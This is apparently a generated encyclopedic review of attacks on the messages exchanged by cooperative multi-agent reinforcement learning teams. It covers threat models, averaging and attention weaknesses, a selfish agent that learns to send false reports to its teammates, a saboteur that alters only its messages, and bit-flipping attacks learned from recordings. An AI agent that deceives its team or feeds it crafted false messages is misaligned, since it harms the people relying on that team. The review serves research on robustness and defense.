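# Adversarial messages in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: attacks and defenses

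## What do learned teams tell each other, and who can tamper with it?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, simulated cars or units in a video game, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents often send each other messages because each sees only part of what is going on. An adversarial message is one that an attacker has forged or altered to make the agent receiving it decide badly. The attacker needs no access to that agent's sensors, motors or software. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) still describes attacks on messages in transit as a nascent topic.

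### How a team learns to communicate

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Its policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations and the messages it receives to an action or a message. Performance is usually measured by the return, the total reward from one episode (one run of the task from start to finish). In a cooperative team, the members share one reward or maximize the sum of their rewards, so an honest member has nothing to gain from misleading the others.

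A team of nine drones might search an area for missing people. Each drone's camera covers a small patch of ground, so the drone must act without knowing the full state of the world, a condition called partial observability. At every time step, each drone sends a message to each of the other eight and receives one from each of them. A drone over an empty field may learn from one of these messages that a teammate has spotted something to the east, and turn that way. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks and a defense on FoodCollector, a simulated search task with the same number of agents and messages.

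Messages can greatly improve such a team's performance. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, trained simulated cars to cross a road junction while seeing only the cells right next to them. With one type of network, 20.6 percent of episodes contained a collision when the cars could not communicate, and 2.2 percent when they could. Cars with no vision, relying on messages alone, got through without a collision about 90 percent of the time. The gain was smaller in Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where six agents exploring a grid earned an average return of 67.1 with messages and 63.2 without. The gap widened to 52.9 against 38.9 when only one half of a divided map counted. The size of the gain roughly indicates how heavily agents rely on their teammates'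 messages.

When agents learn together, each one faces a changing environment because its teammates are changing their policies too. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes the common remedy, centralized training with decentralized execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use information that no single agent has. It often includes a critic, an extra network that takes all agents' actions and internal states as input and estimates future return. At execution time, each agent acts without the critic, using only its own observations and the messages it receives. In many systems all agents run copies of the same network.

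In the attacks relevant here, the policies' weights are frozen before the attack begins. This helps an attacker in two ways. The team trained only with honest messages, so it was never rewarded for doubting one. And an attacker who obtains a copy of the policies can take time to experiment on it, because the deployed team will not learn from being fooled.

### The formal model

The standard description of the problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the actions that the agents take in it.) Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, use a version with a message channel. There are $N$ agents. The world is in a state $s$, and agent $i$ receives only a partial observation $o_i$ of it. The agent keeps a history $\tau_i$ of its own observations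 and actions, and holds an incoming message $m_i^{\text{in}}$, which combines whatever its teammates have sent. From these it chooses an action $a_i$ and an outgoing message $m_i^{\text{out}}$, with a separate policy for each:

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid \tau_i, m_i^{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i^{\text{out}} \sim \nu_i(\cdot \mid \tau_i, m_i^{\text{in}})$$

A communication protocol determines who hears whom, and how the messages of several senders combine into one $m_i^{\text{in}}$. The actions of all agents together, written $\mathbf{a}$, move the world to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and earn the team a reward $r = R(s, \mathbf{a})$. Training looks for policies that maximize the expected discounted return

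$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $t$ counts time steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Messages appear in neither $P$ nor $R$, so a false message does not by itself change the environment or the team's reward. It does harm only through $\pi_i$, when a receiver acts on it, or through $\nu_i$, when a receiver passes on its influence. In the simplest attack that Xue and colleagues define, the attacker adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the genuine message, so that $m^{\text{adv}} = m^{\text{out}} + \delta$, and chooses $\delta$ to minimize the same sum that the team learned to maximize.

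### Five ways for a message to enter a decision

In the simplest design, agents share all or part of their observations. In FoodCollector, a message consists of eight numbers, two for the sender's position and six for the distances its sensors report to a piece of food. The receiver's network takes these as input along with the receiver's own observation. With nine agents, the observation has 93 numbers and the eight messages add 64, so about two fifths of the policy's input comes from teammates. A human can read such messages, but that offers little protection because a false sighting has the same form as a true one. The drawback of this design is bandwidth, since observations from a camera or a large sensor array may be too big to send at every step.

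Learned communication gets around this by letting training shape the content of the messages, which may then have no meaning that a human can read. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built an early example, CommNet, in which agents average each other's internal states. Each agent $j$ has a hidden state $h_j$, a list of numbers inside its network that encodes what it has seen. The agent receives the mean of the others' hidden states and updates its own with a learned function $f$:

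$$c_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} h_i, \qquad h_j^{\text{new}} = f(h_j, c_j)$$

The agents can exchange messages several times before acting. The researchers found that most of the vectors sent by the cars at the junction were close to zero, with a few distinct clusters, so the cars were largely silent until they had something to report. With nine drones, each receiver averages the messages from the other eight, so each message has a weight of one eighth. An error of 8 in one coordinate of one message therefore shifts that coordinate of the average by 1, and an attacker who can add an error of any size can move the average to any value. The receiver also can't tell which message was altered, because the network that chooses its action receives only the average.

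Attention replaces the equal weights with learned ones. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into a signature $k_i$, which describes the kind of receiver the message is for, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content. The receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state, scores every signature against it, and adds up the values in proportion to the scores:

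$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the signature, and the sums include the agent's own message. The weights $\alpha_{ji}$ add up to 1. In one of the tasks, an agent that had to find something blue began to attend to a teammate just as that teammate passed a blue object. A malicious sender can exploit this mechanism because it writes its own signature. If all nine scores are equal, each message has a weight of 11 percent. If one sender raises its score to 5 while the others stay at 0, its weight becomes $e^5/(e^5+8)$, or about 95 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for the eight honest messages combined. To do this on purpose, the attacker has to guess or learn which signatures match the receiver's query.

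In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), agents instead choose messages from a small set of discrete symbols. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) treats sending a symbol as another kind of action. The agent's network estimates a Q-value, or expected return, for each action and each symbol. The agent usually picks the action and symbol with the highest estimates, but occasionally chooses at random, and its teammates receive the symbol at the next step. The paper's other method, DIAL, lets agents exchange real numbers during training, so that corrections can pass from the receiver's network back to the sender's, and rounds them to symbols afterwards. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) counts both methods among the seminal designs, along with CommNet.

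A small alphabet limits an attacker who can send only valid messages. Standen and colleagues tested a RIAL team with four possible messages, so such an attacker would have had only three false ones to choose from at each step. Their own attack did not have this limit and could change the numbers in a message to values between those of the valid messages.

Graph neural networks extend the reach of a message beyond direct contact. They treat agents as the nodes of a graph and working radio links as its edges. Blumenkamp and Prorok write one layer of such a network as

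$$\mathbf{X}' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbf{S}^k \mathbf{X} \mathbf{H}_k$$

Each row of $\mathbf{X}$ is one agent's message. The matrix $\mathbf{S}$ has a 1 wherever two agents have a link, so $\mathbf{S}^k$ gathers messages from agents $k$ links away, and the learned matrix $\mathbf{H}_k$ sets how to use information from that distance. In practice, agents relay this information to their neighbors. Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, taught simulated robots to flock this way, though by imitating a controller with full information and not by reinforcement learning. Each robot forwards a blend of its neighbors' messages rather than each message separately, and information from $k$ links away is $k$ steps old when it arrives. If drone 3 sends a false message to drone 4, then drone 7, which has no link to drone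 3, receives part of the false information one step later. That information arrives mixed with honest data in a message from drone 4, which is working as designed.

None of these designs has become standard. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 29 publications and concluded that the best choice depends heavily on the problem. Some systems route all messages through a central node. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider this realistic in a warehouse but hard to arrange for a fleet of drones, because every agent needs a perfect link to the center. A defense that works with only one design, such as attention, leaves many teams unprotected.

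### Where an attacker can sit

An outside forger can transmit messages but is not a member of the team. Adding its own messages to the team's traffic is called message injection, and sending them under another agent's identity is called spoofing. How much an injected message can do without spoofing depends on the team's design. CommNet averages messages from a varying number of senders, so an extra message is included in the average. If a drone instead keeps one slot for each of its eight teammates, it has no slot for a ninth message, and the forger has to spoof one of the eight.

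In message perturbation, an interceptor alters genuine messages between sender and receiver. Standen and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from injection. An interceptor can change the message one drone receives and leave the other seven copies intact, so the sender's other teammates notice nothing.

A compromised agent is a genuine team member under the attacker's control. It is the hardest of these attackers to shut out because it sends false messages under a valid identity. Encryption and digital signatures are designed to stop forgers and interceptors, but Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who has hacked an agent can change its messages before they are sent. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, the compromised agent keeps its original action policy and changes only its messages, so its movements look normal to an observer. Such an agent need not be designed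 to be hostile. Blumenkamp and Prorok showed that an agent that learned to maximize only its own reward, while its teammates' policies were frozen, began to mislead them.

The receiving network cannot distinguish these cases by their position, because in each one the drone receives eight messages, one of which is wrong. A broken sensor can have the same effect, although an accidental error is seldom the most damaging one possible.

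### What a threat model fixes

An experiment on attacks means little without its threat model, which *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the assumptions about the attacker, particularly what information the attacker has. A threat model for attacks on messages needs to specify several more things.

The number of messages the attacker controls is usually written $C$. Sun and colleagues assume that $C$ is less than half of the $N-1$ messages an agent receives, which for the nine drones means at most three of eight. They argue that each additional channel takes more of the attacker's resources and that corrupting a majority would probably be noticed. This is reasonable if the attacker intercepts messages and must tamper with links one at a time, but less convincing if the attacker compromises the agents themselves and they all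 run the same software, since a flaw that gives access to one drone may give access to all nine.

Papers also differ on how far a false message may depart from the true one. Standen and colleagues cap the $L^2$ distance between the two (the square root of the summed squared differences) at 1. Sun and colleagues set no cap. They argue that a small limit excludes many realistic attacks, because swapping one word in a sentence can change its numerical encoding a great deal while the sentence still looks ordinary. Similarly, a drone could report a plausible position on the wrong side of the map.

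An attacker who attacks at every step does not have to choose the right moments, but is easier to detect. Standen and colleagues compared attacks on roughly 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps in an episode.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the network weights of the victim, the honest agent whose decision the false message is meant to change, and black-box otherwise. The term "white-box" is not always used so strictly. Sun and colleagues apply it to an attacker who knows the victim's reward. Xue and colleagues consider white-box access too idealized for many realistic settings, while Standen and colleagues deliberately assume it to explore the worst case.

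Some attackers can also mount an adaptive attack, which they design or retrain against the defense in use. Random messages, or messages crafted to fool an undefended team, are a much easier test, and a defense that withstands them may still fail against an adaptive attack.

Finally, the attacker's goal may be to ruin one victim's decisions or to lower the whole team's return, and the two goals require different measurements. Three of the threat models compare as follows.

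| Work | What the attacker controls | Limit on the change | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Up to $C$ of the $N-1$ messages reaching one agent | None | White-box or black-box | Lower one victim's reward |
| Xue and colleagues | The messages that one agent sends (two agents in some tests) | No fixed cap, but a penalty that grows with the change | Black-box | Lower the team's return |
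| Standen and colleagues | A chosen number of the messages reaching one agent, at chosen steps | $L^2$ distance of at most 1 | White-box | Lower the team's return through one victim |

### The standard test tasks

Most of the experiments use a handful of small simulated tasks.

- Predator-prey: in the version of Xue and colleagues, three predators on a 7 × 7 grid hunt six prey that move at random. Each predator sees only the 3 × 3 patch around it, and a catch takes at least two predators acting at the same moment.
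- Traffic junction: cars follow fixed routes through one or more crossings, and at each step a car can only advance or brake. A collision costs 10 points, and every step on the road costs a little more than the one before.
- Grid coverage: agents must visit every free cell of a map as fast as possible. In the version of Blumenkamp and Prorok, an agent earns reward only for a cell that nobody has visited yet, so there is a fixed supply to divide.
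- StarCraft micromanagement: each learning agent commands one unit in a small battle against the computer opponent built into the game StarCraft II. Results usually appear as the share of battles won.
- FoodCollector: nine agents each look for food of their own color and avoid poison. An agent loses half a point at every step until it has eaten all its food, and a further point when it touches poison.

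FoodCollector is useful for studying messages because its agents want different food and their actions do not affect one another, so they can help or harm one another only through messages. In the other tasks, one agent's bad decision can also harm others physically, as when a misled car hits an honest one.

Papers can use the same name for rather different games. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe a predator-prey task in which the prey never moves, and traffic junction tasks range from 5 cars at one crossing to 20 cars at four. So returns from two papers are seldom comparable. It is safer to compare each attacked team with its own clean performance, meaning its performance when nobody is attacking.

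## Can one lying agent bring down a cooperative team?

One false report can mislead a receiver that trusts all its teammates equally. Suppose a drone locates a target along a road by averaging the reports of its eight teammates. Seven correctly report position 10, and the eighth, a compromised agent, reports 90. The average is (7 × 10 + 90) / 8 = 20, so the drone searches a stretch of road where no teammate reported the target. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives and an attacker learns to send it extreme coordinates.

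The liar can also choose where the drone goes. If $n$ honest senders report $h$ and the liar wants the average to be $T$, it has to report

$$x = (n+1)\,T - n h$$

To move the drone to position 50, the liar must report 8 × 50 − 7 × 10 = 330. If the road ends at 100 and the drone ignores positions beyond that, the liar can raise the average to at most 21.25. The error therefore depends on how many honest reports are averaged with the false one and on how extreme a report the receiver will accept.

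### How a false message becomes a wrong action

Many learned agents take the action with the highest Q-value, or estimated return, and few act on a plain average. A false message shifts these estimates, but it changes the agent's behavior only if a different action then has the highest Q-value.

Xue and colleagues illustrate this with three actions. Without an attack, the agent's estimates are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.76, and it takes the second action. The false message raises the third estimate to 0.93 and leaves the others unchanged, so the agent takes the third action instead. The attacker had to close a gap of only 0.14, but by the agent's original estimates, the switch also lowers expected return by only 0.14. Mistakes that are easy to cause tend to do little damage, so to do serious harm an attacker must either change the estimates more or cause many small mistakes over an episode. Standen and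 colleagues even found cases in which the induced actions raised the team's reward.

A false message can also mislead agents that never hear from the liar directly. Take four drones in a line, A to D, whose radios reach only the drones next to them. A falsely reports a target at 90, while the others report 10. In each round of communication, every drone averages its neighbors' numbers from the previous round.

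- Round 1: B averages A's 90 and C's 10, and gets 50.
- Round 2: C averages B's 50 and D's 10, and gets 30.
- Round 3: D, whose only neighbor is C, gets 30.

D is three links away from A and still ends up with a position that is off by 20, although B, C and D all calculated correctly. Graph neural networks pass information along in much the same way, but with learned weights. In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019), each robot acts on information fused from up to $K$ hops away. Increasing $K$ lets each robot use information from farther away, but it also lets a lying robot's messages influence more of the team.

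### A selfish agent learns to lie

In 2020, Blumenkamp and Prorok were the first to demonstrate that an agent can learn to mislead a trained team through its messages. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) had already shown, in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that an attack on one agent can ruin a team's performance. They manipulated what one StarCraft unit observed, rather than the messages between agents, so that it acted badly, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9 percent to zero.

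Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team on each of three tasks. They then froze the team's policies, replaced one member with a new agent, and trained only that agent, using only its own reward. The agent was not rewarded for harming or deceiving others.

In the first task, six agents cover a 24 × 24 grid with obstacles in 40 percent of its cells. In the second, six agents start in the left half of a grid, pass through a gap one cell wide, and earn reward only for covering the right half. In the third, 16 agents in a 12 × 12 warehouse each head for an assigned goal and earn one point for every step they spend at the goal, up to 50. Only one agent fits in a cell, and no agent can see where the others are, so they need messages to keep out of each other's way.

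The selfish agent learns to move and to communicate at the same time. Its weights $\theta$ follow the gradient

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_j(a_j \mid z)\; A_n\right]$$

where $z$ stands for what all the agents observe and $A_n$, the selfish agent's advantage, measures how much better its own return is than expected. The sum includes the teammates' actions. Their policies no longer change, but the probability that teammate $j$ takes action $a_j$ still depends on $\theta$, because the selfish agent's message is one of the inputs. Training therefore reinforces any message that leads teammates to do something useful to the sender. Computing this gradient takes the teammates' weights, so the method counts as white-box, even though the researchers did not set out to build the most damaging attack they could.

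The table gives the average return per agent.

| Task (agents) | Whose return | All honest, with messages | All honest, no messages | Selfish agent, messages on | Selfish agent, messages off | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (6) | Team | 67.1 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage (6) | Team | 52.9 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
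| | Selfish agent | – | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Path planning (16) | Team | 29.1 | 22.4 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

When the selfish agent's messages were turned on, its teammates lost 32 percent of their return in coverage, 34 percent in split coverage and 69 percent in path planning. In all three tasks they did worse than a team that had never communicated, although the difference in split coverage is well within the spread between episodes.

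Turning off the agent's messages helps separate the effect of its lies from that of its other selfish behavior, such as taking cells that a teammate was about to cover. In path planning, the teammates lost 20.2 points each with the messages on and only 1.1 with them off, so nearly all of the harm came through communication. In coverage, the loss was 21.5 points with the messages on and 8.5 with them off. The separation is imperfect because a silent agent also withholds true information that the team would have used.

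The selfish agent gained much less than its teammates lost. In the warehouse it earned 37.7 points, 8.6 more than the average member of the honest team, while its 15 teammates together lost about 303. Their losses did not affect its reward, so it had no incentive to limit them.

To find out what the selfish agent was sending, the researchers trained an interpreter, a separate network that reconstructs an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on 50,000 samples from the cooperative agents, then applied it to every agent's messages. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they had seen, while the selfish agent's messages decoded into false coverage maps in the first two tasks and a false goal in the third. A poor match alone would not prove deception, because the selfish agent might have been using a different code that was absent from the interpreter's training data. But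 its teammates had also learned only the cooperative code, and a second interpreter, trained on the output of the communication network, showed that their representation of the covered area had become wrong.

### When lying pays, and when the team recovers

The selfish agent learned to lie only when it competed with its teammates for something. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested this by placing it alone in one half of a divided map while the team covered the other half. The radio links still worked, but the agent's messages no longer affected anyone's performance. When they put it in the same half as the team, its messages became harmful again. If nothing a teammate does can change the selfish agent's return, no message can raise that return more than another, so the training gradient does not favor false ones.

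Agents compete for unvisited cells in the coverage tasks and for floor space in the warehouse. Many real teams also share a limited resource, such as a landing pad or a charging station. If an operator adds an agent with its own reward to such a team, the agent could learn to lie without the operator intending it.

The researchers also let the cooperative agents resume training with the selfish agent present. The team recovered to between 91 and 96 percent of its original return, and the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned when it could not communicate at all, for example 5.6 points against 17.8 in the warehouse. This suggests that the team was vulnerable largely because it had never met a liar in training, not because of a permanent flaw in its network design. However, a deployed team with frozen policies would not get this further training. The researchers left the case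 in which both sides keep learning to future work, so their result does not establish whether the team would stay ahead of an agent that adapted its lies in turn.

### A saboteur that changes only its messages

Xue and colleagues studied an attacker whose goal is to make the team fail. They trained a team, picked one member at random and added a network that alters its outgoing messages. The compromised agent keeps its original action policy, so any loss of return comes from the altered messages alone.

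The attacking network is small, with three layers of 64 units. It takes in the agent's history, the message it received and the message it was about to send, and produces a disturbance $\delta$ to add to the outgoing message. Training maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m^{\text{out}} - m^{\text{adv}}\right)^2\right]$$

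The first term comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed, so the advantage $A$ is positive when a disturbance hurts the team more than expected. The ratio $\rho$ compares how likely the network is to produce that disturbance now with how likely it was before the last update. The network learns to produce damaging disturbances more often, and clipping $\rho$ discourages it from changing too much in one step. The attacker does not need the teammates' weights, but it must observe the team's reward over many practice episodes.

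The second term penalizes changes to the message, which is meant to make the attack harder to detect. The penalty is mild at $\alpha$ = 0.001, since changing one number in a message by 10 adds only 0.1, while a single catch in predator-prey earns the team 10 points. In one StarCraft example, the altered messages looked quite different from the originals, and the false message changed which of eight actions an honest unit ranked first.

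The results varied considerably from one design to another:

- CommNet, which averages messages, lost 40 percent of its return in predator-prey when failed catches cost nothing, and 33 percent when each failed catch cost half a point.
- TarMAC, which uses attention, fell from 99.9 to 87.2 percent success at a traffic junction with up to five cars. On a larger map with up to 20 cars it fell from 94.9 to 88.75 percent.
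- NDQ, a design that trains agents to communicate as little as possible, won far fewer battles on two StarCraft maps in which the learning team has three units.

The CommNet figures may understate the damage an attacker can do, because the researchers stopped training the attacker once the team's return reached a preset threshold. They wanted a fixed opponent for their message filter, a defense that tries to detect and repair false messages. The 20-car result is weak evidence of any damage, since its 95 percent confidence interval (plus or minus 7.29 points) includes the team's performance without an attack.

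Early in its training, the attacking network produces essentially random disturbances, and CommNet's return did not obviously fall until the network had learned which disturbances worked. A team can therefore pass a test with random noise in its messages and still be vulnerable to deliberately false ones. The size of the noise also matters. Sun and colleagues replaced whole messages with random values from the valid range, which can be far from the true values, and this sharply reduced an undefended agent's reward.

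### Self-interest against sabotage

In the earlier work, the selfish agent learned its messages through training, and its victims were members of a cooperative team. Xue and colleagues therefore undersell that work when they describe it as random noise in competitive games and call such attacks inefficient. In relative terms, the selfish agent often did more damage than the saboteur, reducing the team's return by up to 69 percent. This does not show that selfishness is the greater danger, because the selfish agent had several advantages. It could change its movements as well as its messages, its training used its teammates' weights, and it was not penalized for sending messages far from the truth.

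The more important difference is that a selfish agent lies only if its teammates' mistakes benefit it, whereas a saboteur gains from any loss to the team. A designer can remove a selfish agent's incentive to lie by giving agents separate resources or a truly shared reward, but neither measure affects a saboteur. However, sabotage requires somebody to take over an agent and train it to harm the team, while selfish lying can arise from a badly chosen reward without an attacker.

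A team member can also do harm through its actions. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) describes an attack in which one agent steers its teammates into a bad joint outcome purely by how it acts. The attack succeeded both in simulation and on real robot swarms, whereas the experiments on lying messages described here all took place in simulation. These results suggest that Xue and colleagues were too quick to set aside attacks through actions, which they thought often look bizarre and are easy to detect.

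### What does "one agent suffices" mean?

Results from the smallest teams are weak evidence about swarms, because a liar in a small team sends a larger share of the messages each teammate receives. The predator-prey team in which CommNet lost 40 percent had three members, as did the StarCraft teams, so each honest agent heard from only two others, one of them lying. In the averaging example, a drone with two teammates who report 10 and 90 would go to 50. If it had 19 teammates, and one reported 90 while the rest reported 10, it would go to about 14.

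Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured this dilution directly in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. Their vehicles detect the objects around them by sharing intermediate outputs that a neural network computes from their laser scans. They do not use reinforcement learning. One vehicle in each scene adds a small disturbance to its message. The table shows detection scores out of 100 for two ways of combining messages.

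| Vehicles, including one attacker | Graph network, no attack | Graph network, attacked | Plain averaging, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 41.8 |

The attack made detection almost useless with two vehicles, but with six the graph network lost less than a fifth of its score. Plain averaging still lost more than half of its score with six vehicles, so the damage depends on more than the number of honest members. Adding attackers also undoes the benefit of a larger team. With three attackers among six vehicles, the graph network's score fell to 51.6 when each attacker worked alone and to 35.1 when they planned their disturbances together.

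A larger team is safer only if its members also refuse extreme messages. Tu and colleagues allowed the attacker to change each number in its message by at most 0.1. An attacker that can send any value can make up for extra honest senders by exaggerating more. To move the average from 10 to 20, it has to claim 90 against 7 honest reports and 200 against 18.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger teams were not reliably safer. TarMAC lost about 13 percentage points with up to five cars and about 6 with up to 20, which fits the idea of dilution but is too uncertain to confirm it. The worst damage in any of the lying experiments was to the second-largest team, the 16 warehouse agents. Crowding is a likely reason, since an agent that takes a wrong turn in a narrow aisle blocks others even if they didn't believe the lie.

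It also matters which agent lies. On one of the StarCraft maps, only the Overseer unit knows where the enemy is, and it has to tell the other two units. A false message from the Overseer could send the whole team the wrong way, while the other two have no such information to falsify. Xue and colleagues picked their attacker at random, so their results describe a typical compromised agent rather than the worst one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agents in large teams that do the most damage when compromised, though their compromised agents act badly instead of lying. Their search method found more damaging groups of agents than the alternatives did in 17 of 18 tasks. Finding the worst group is computationally hard (NP-hard), but an attacker could still do damage without finding it.

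Misleading one agent does not always bring down the team. Sun and colleagues attacked a single victim in teams of nine and ten and measured only that victim's reward. Under the strongest learned attacks, an undefended victim sometimes did worse than an agent that could not communicate. In FoodCollector, where agents affect each other only through messages, the rest of the team could carry on as before, but in the warehouse the whole team did worse.

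All of these teams had also trained only on honest messages, and the recovery after retraining suggests that much of the weakness came from that training. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out that the receiver of a learned message has little basis for telling whether it has been manipulated. The experiments support only the claim that one member can badly damage a small or crowded team that has learned to trust every message and can no longer learn.

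There is little direct evidence on larger teams, so it is still unclear how much damage a single well-trained liar could do among 100 agents. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) simulated grids of 25 and 100 communicating traffic lights and compromised 10 to 30 percent of them. But the attacks corrupted what the lights observed or how they acted, rather than crafting misleading messages, and the study mainly measured how well a detector could identify the compromised lights.

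## What must an attacker know, and which false messages do real harm?

Both lying agents described so far had advantages that an attacker may lack. The selfish agent of Blumenkamp and Prorok trained using its teammates' network weights, and the saboteur of Xue and colleagues practiced against the team for many episodes while observing its reward. An attacker targeting a deployed team of drones may have neither the weights nor the chance to practice, but may be able to listen to the drones' messages.

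### Learning an attack from recordings

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* that recordings of a team at work can give an attacker enough information. Their attacker intercepts all messages between agents. It records what the agents observe, send and do, then trains offline, so the team sees no practice attacks that could reveal it. It does harm by flipping some of the 16 bits in each message.

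The attacker first trains a surrogate policy for each agent, a network that predicts the agent's action from its observation and incoming messages. The researchers added slightly noisy copies of the recorded inputs to the training data so that the surrogate would react to small changes much as the real policy does.

The attacker also needs a measure of harm, although it has never seen the team's reward. It assumes that the team is good at its job, so that whatever the team usually does must earn reward. Its own reward is therefore high when the agents do something unusual:

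$$R^{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log \pi_j^{\text{surr}}(a_j \mid o_j, m_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is agent $j$'s observation and $m_j$ is the set of messages it received. An action that the surrogate assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A critic network $Q$ learns to predict the discounted total of this reward from all agents' observations and actions.

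Finally, the attacker trains the network that alters the messages. For each bit $m$, this network outputs a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the altered bit is

$$m^{\text{adv}} = \delta(1-m) + (1-\delta)m$$

The bit stays the same when $\delta = 0$ and flips when $\delta = 1$. The formula also works for values in between, so training can pass corrections back from the critic, through the surrogate policies and the messages, to the attacking network. That network learns to maximize the critic's estimate minus a penalty for each flipped bit. When the network instead wrote the new message directly, it flipped 38.7 percent of the bits in one task and 65 percent in another. With the formula, it needed to flip only 7.5 and 28.3 percent.

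The inferred reward is the weak point because it measures how unusual an action is, not how harmful it is. An attack that made a drone take an equally good detour would score well even though it did no harm. The recordings also contain only normal behavior, so the critic has to extrapolate to the mistakes the attacker hopes to cause.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks in which a team earns reward by reaching a target. In predator-capture-prey, the capturing agents are blind and rely on messages from three predators that see everything. In the partially observable version of predator-prey, each predator sees the prey only when close to it. In speaker-listener, one agent tells another which of three colored places to go to. The table shows how many contacts with the target the team lost in simulation for each flipped bit, compared with an unattacked team.

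| Task | Random flipping | Trained attack | Trained attack with the team's real policies and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | 0.96 | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| Partially observable predator-prey | 0.30 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Speaker-listener | 13.68 | 31.38 | 41.56 |

Access to the real policies and reward made almost no difference in the first two tasks and raised the damage by about a third in speaker-listener. On small tasks like these, good recordings are nearly as useful to an attacker as the weights. But the attacker needs a fair number of recordings, since the surrogates' error leveled off only after somewhat fewer than 5,000 episodes of 100 steps each. The attack lost little of its effect when the team trained for another 10,000 episodes, but no attacker was present during that training.

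### What the robot experiments show

The researchers then ran the attack on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that outside researchers can use remotely. The robots were not allowed to touch, so the researchers worked out the contacts from the recorded paths. The experiment extends the evidence on false messages beyond simulation, but only slightly, because each result is an average over three episodes and the paper does not describe breaking into a real radio link.

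| Task | Reward, trained attack | Reward, random flipping | Contacts, trained attack | Contacts, random flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.71 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Partially observable predator-prey | −0.71 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Speaker-listener | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The middle row seems to contain a copying error. Its two figures for the trained attack match the row above, down to the standard deviations. But Wu and colleagues list the four robots separately, with rewards of −0.81, −0.80, −0.71 and −0.80 and contacts that round to 0.00. Those rewards average −0.78. The rewards under random flipping average −0.02 rather than 0.02. The mistake makes the attack look slightly weaker than it was.

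A bigger limitation is that the table has no result for unattacked robots. Random flipping is also an attack, so the table shows that well-chosen flips do more harm than random ones, but not how much either kind harms the team.

The percentage changes in the paper mean little because a reward that can be positive or negative has no natural zero point. The abstract reports that the attack reduces reward by 201 percent compared with the baseline. Dividing the differences in the table by the baseline rewards gives 294 percent for predator-capture-prey, 105 percent for speaker-listener and 3,650 percent for the remaining task. The last figure is so large only because that task's baseline reward is close to zero.

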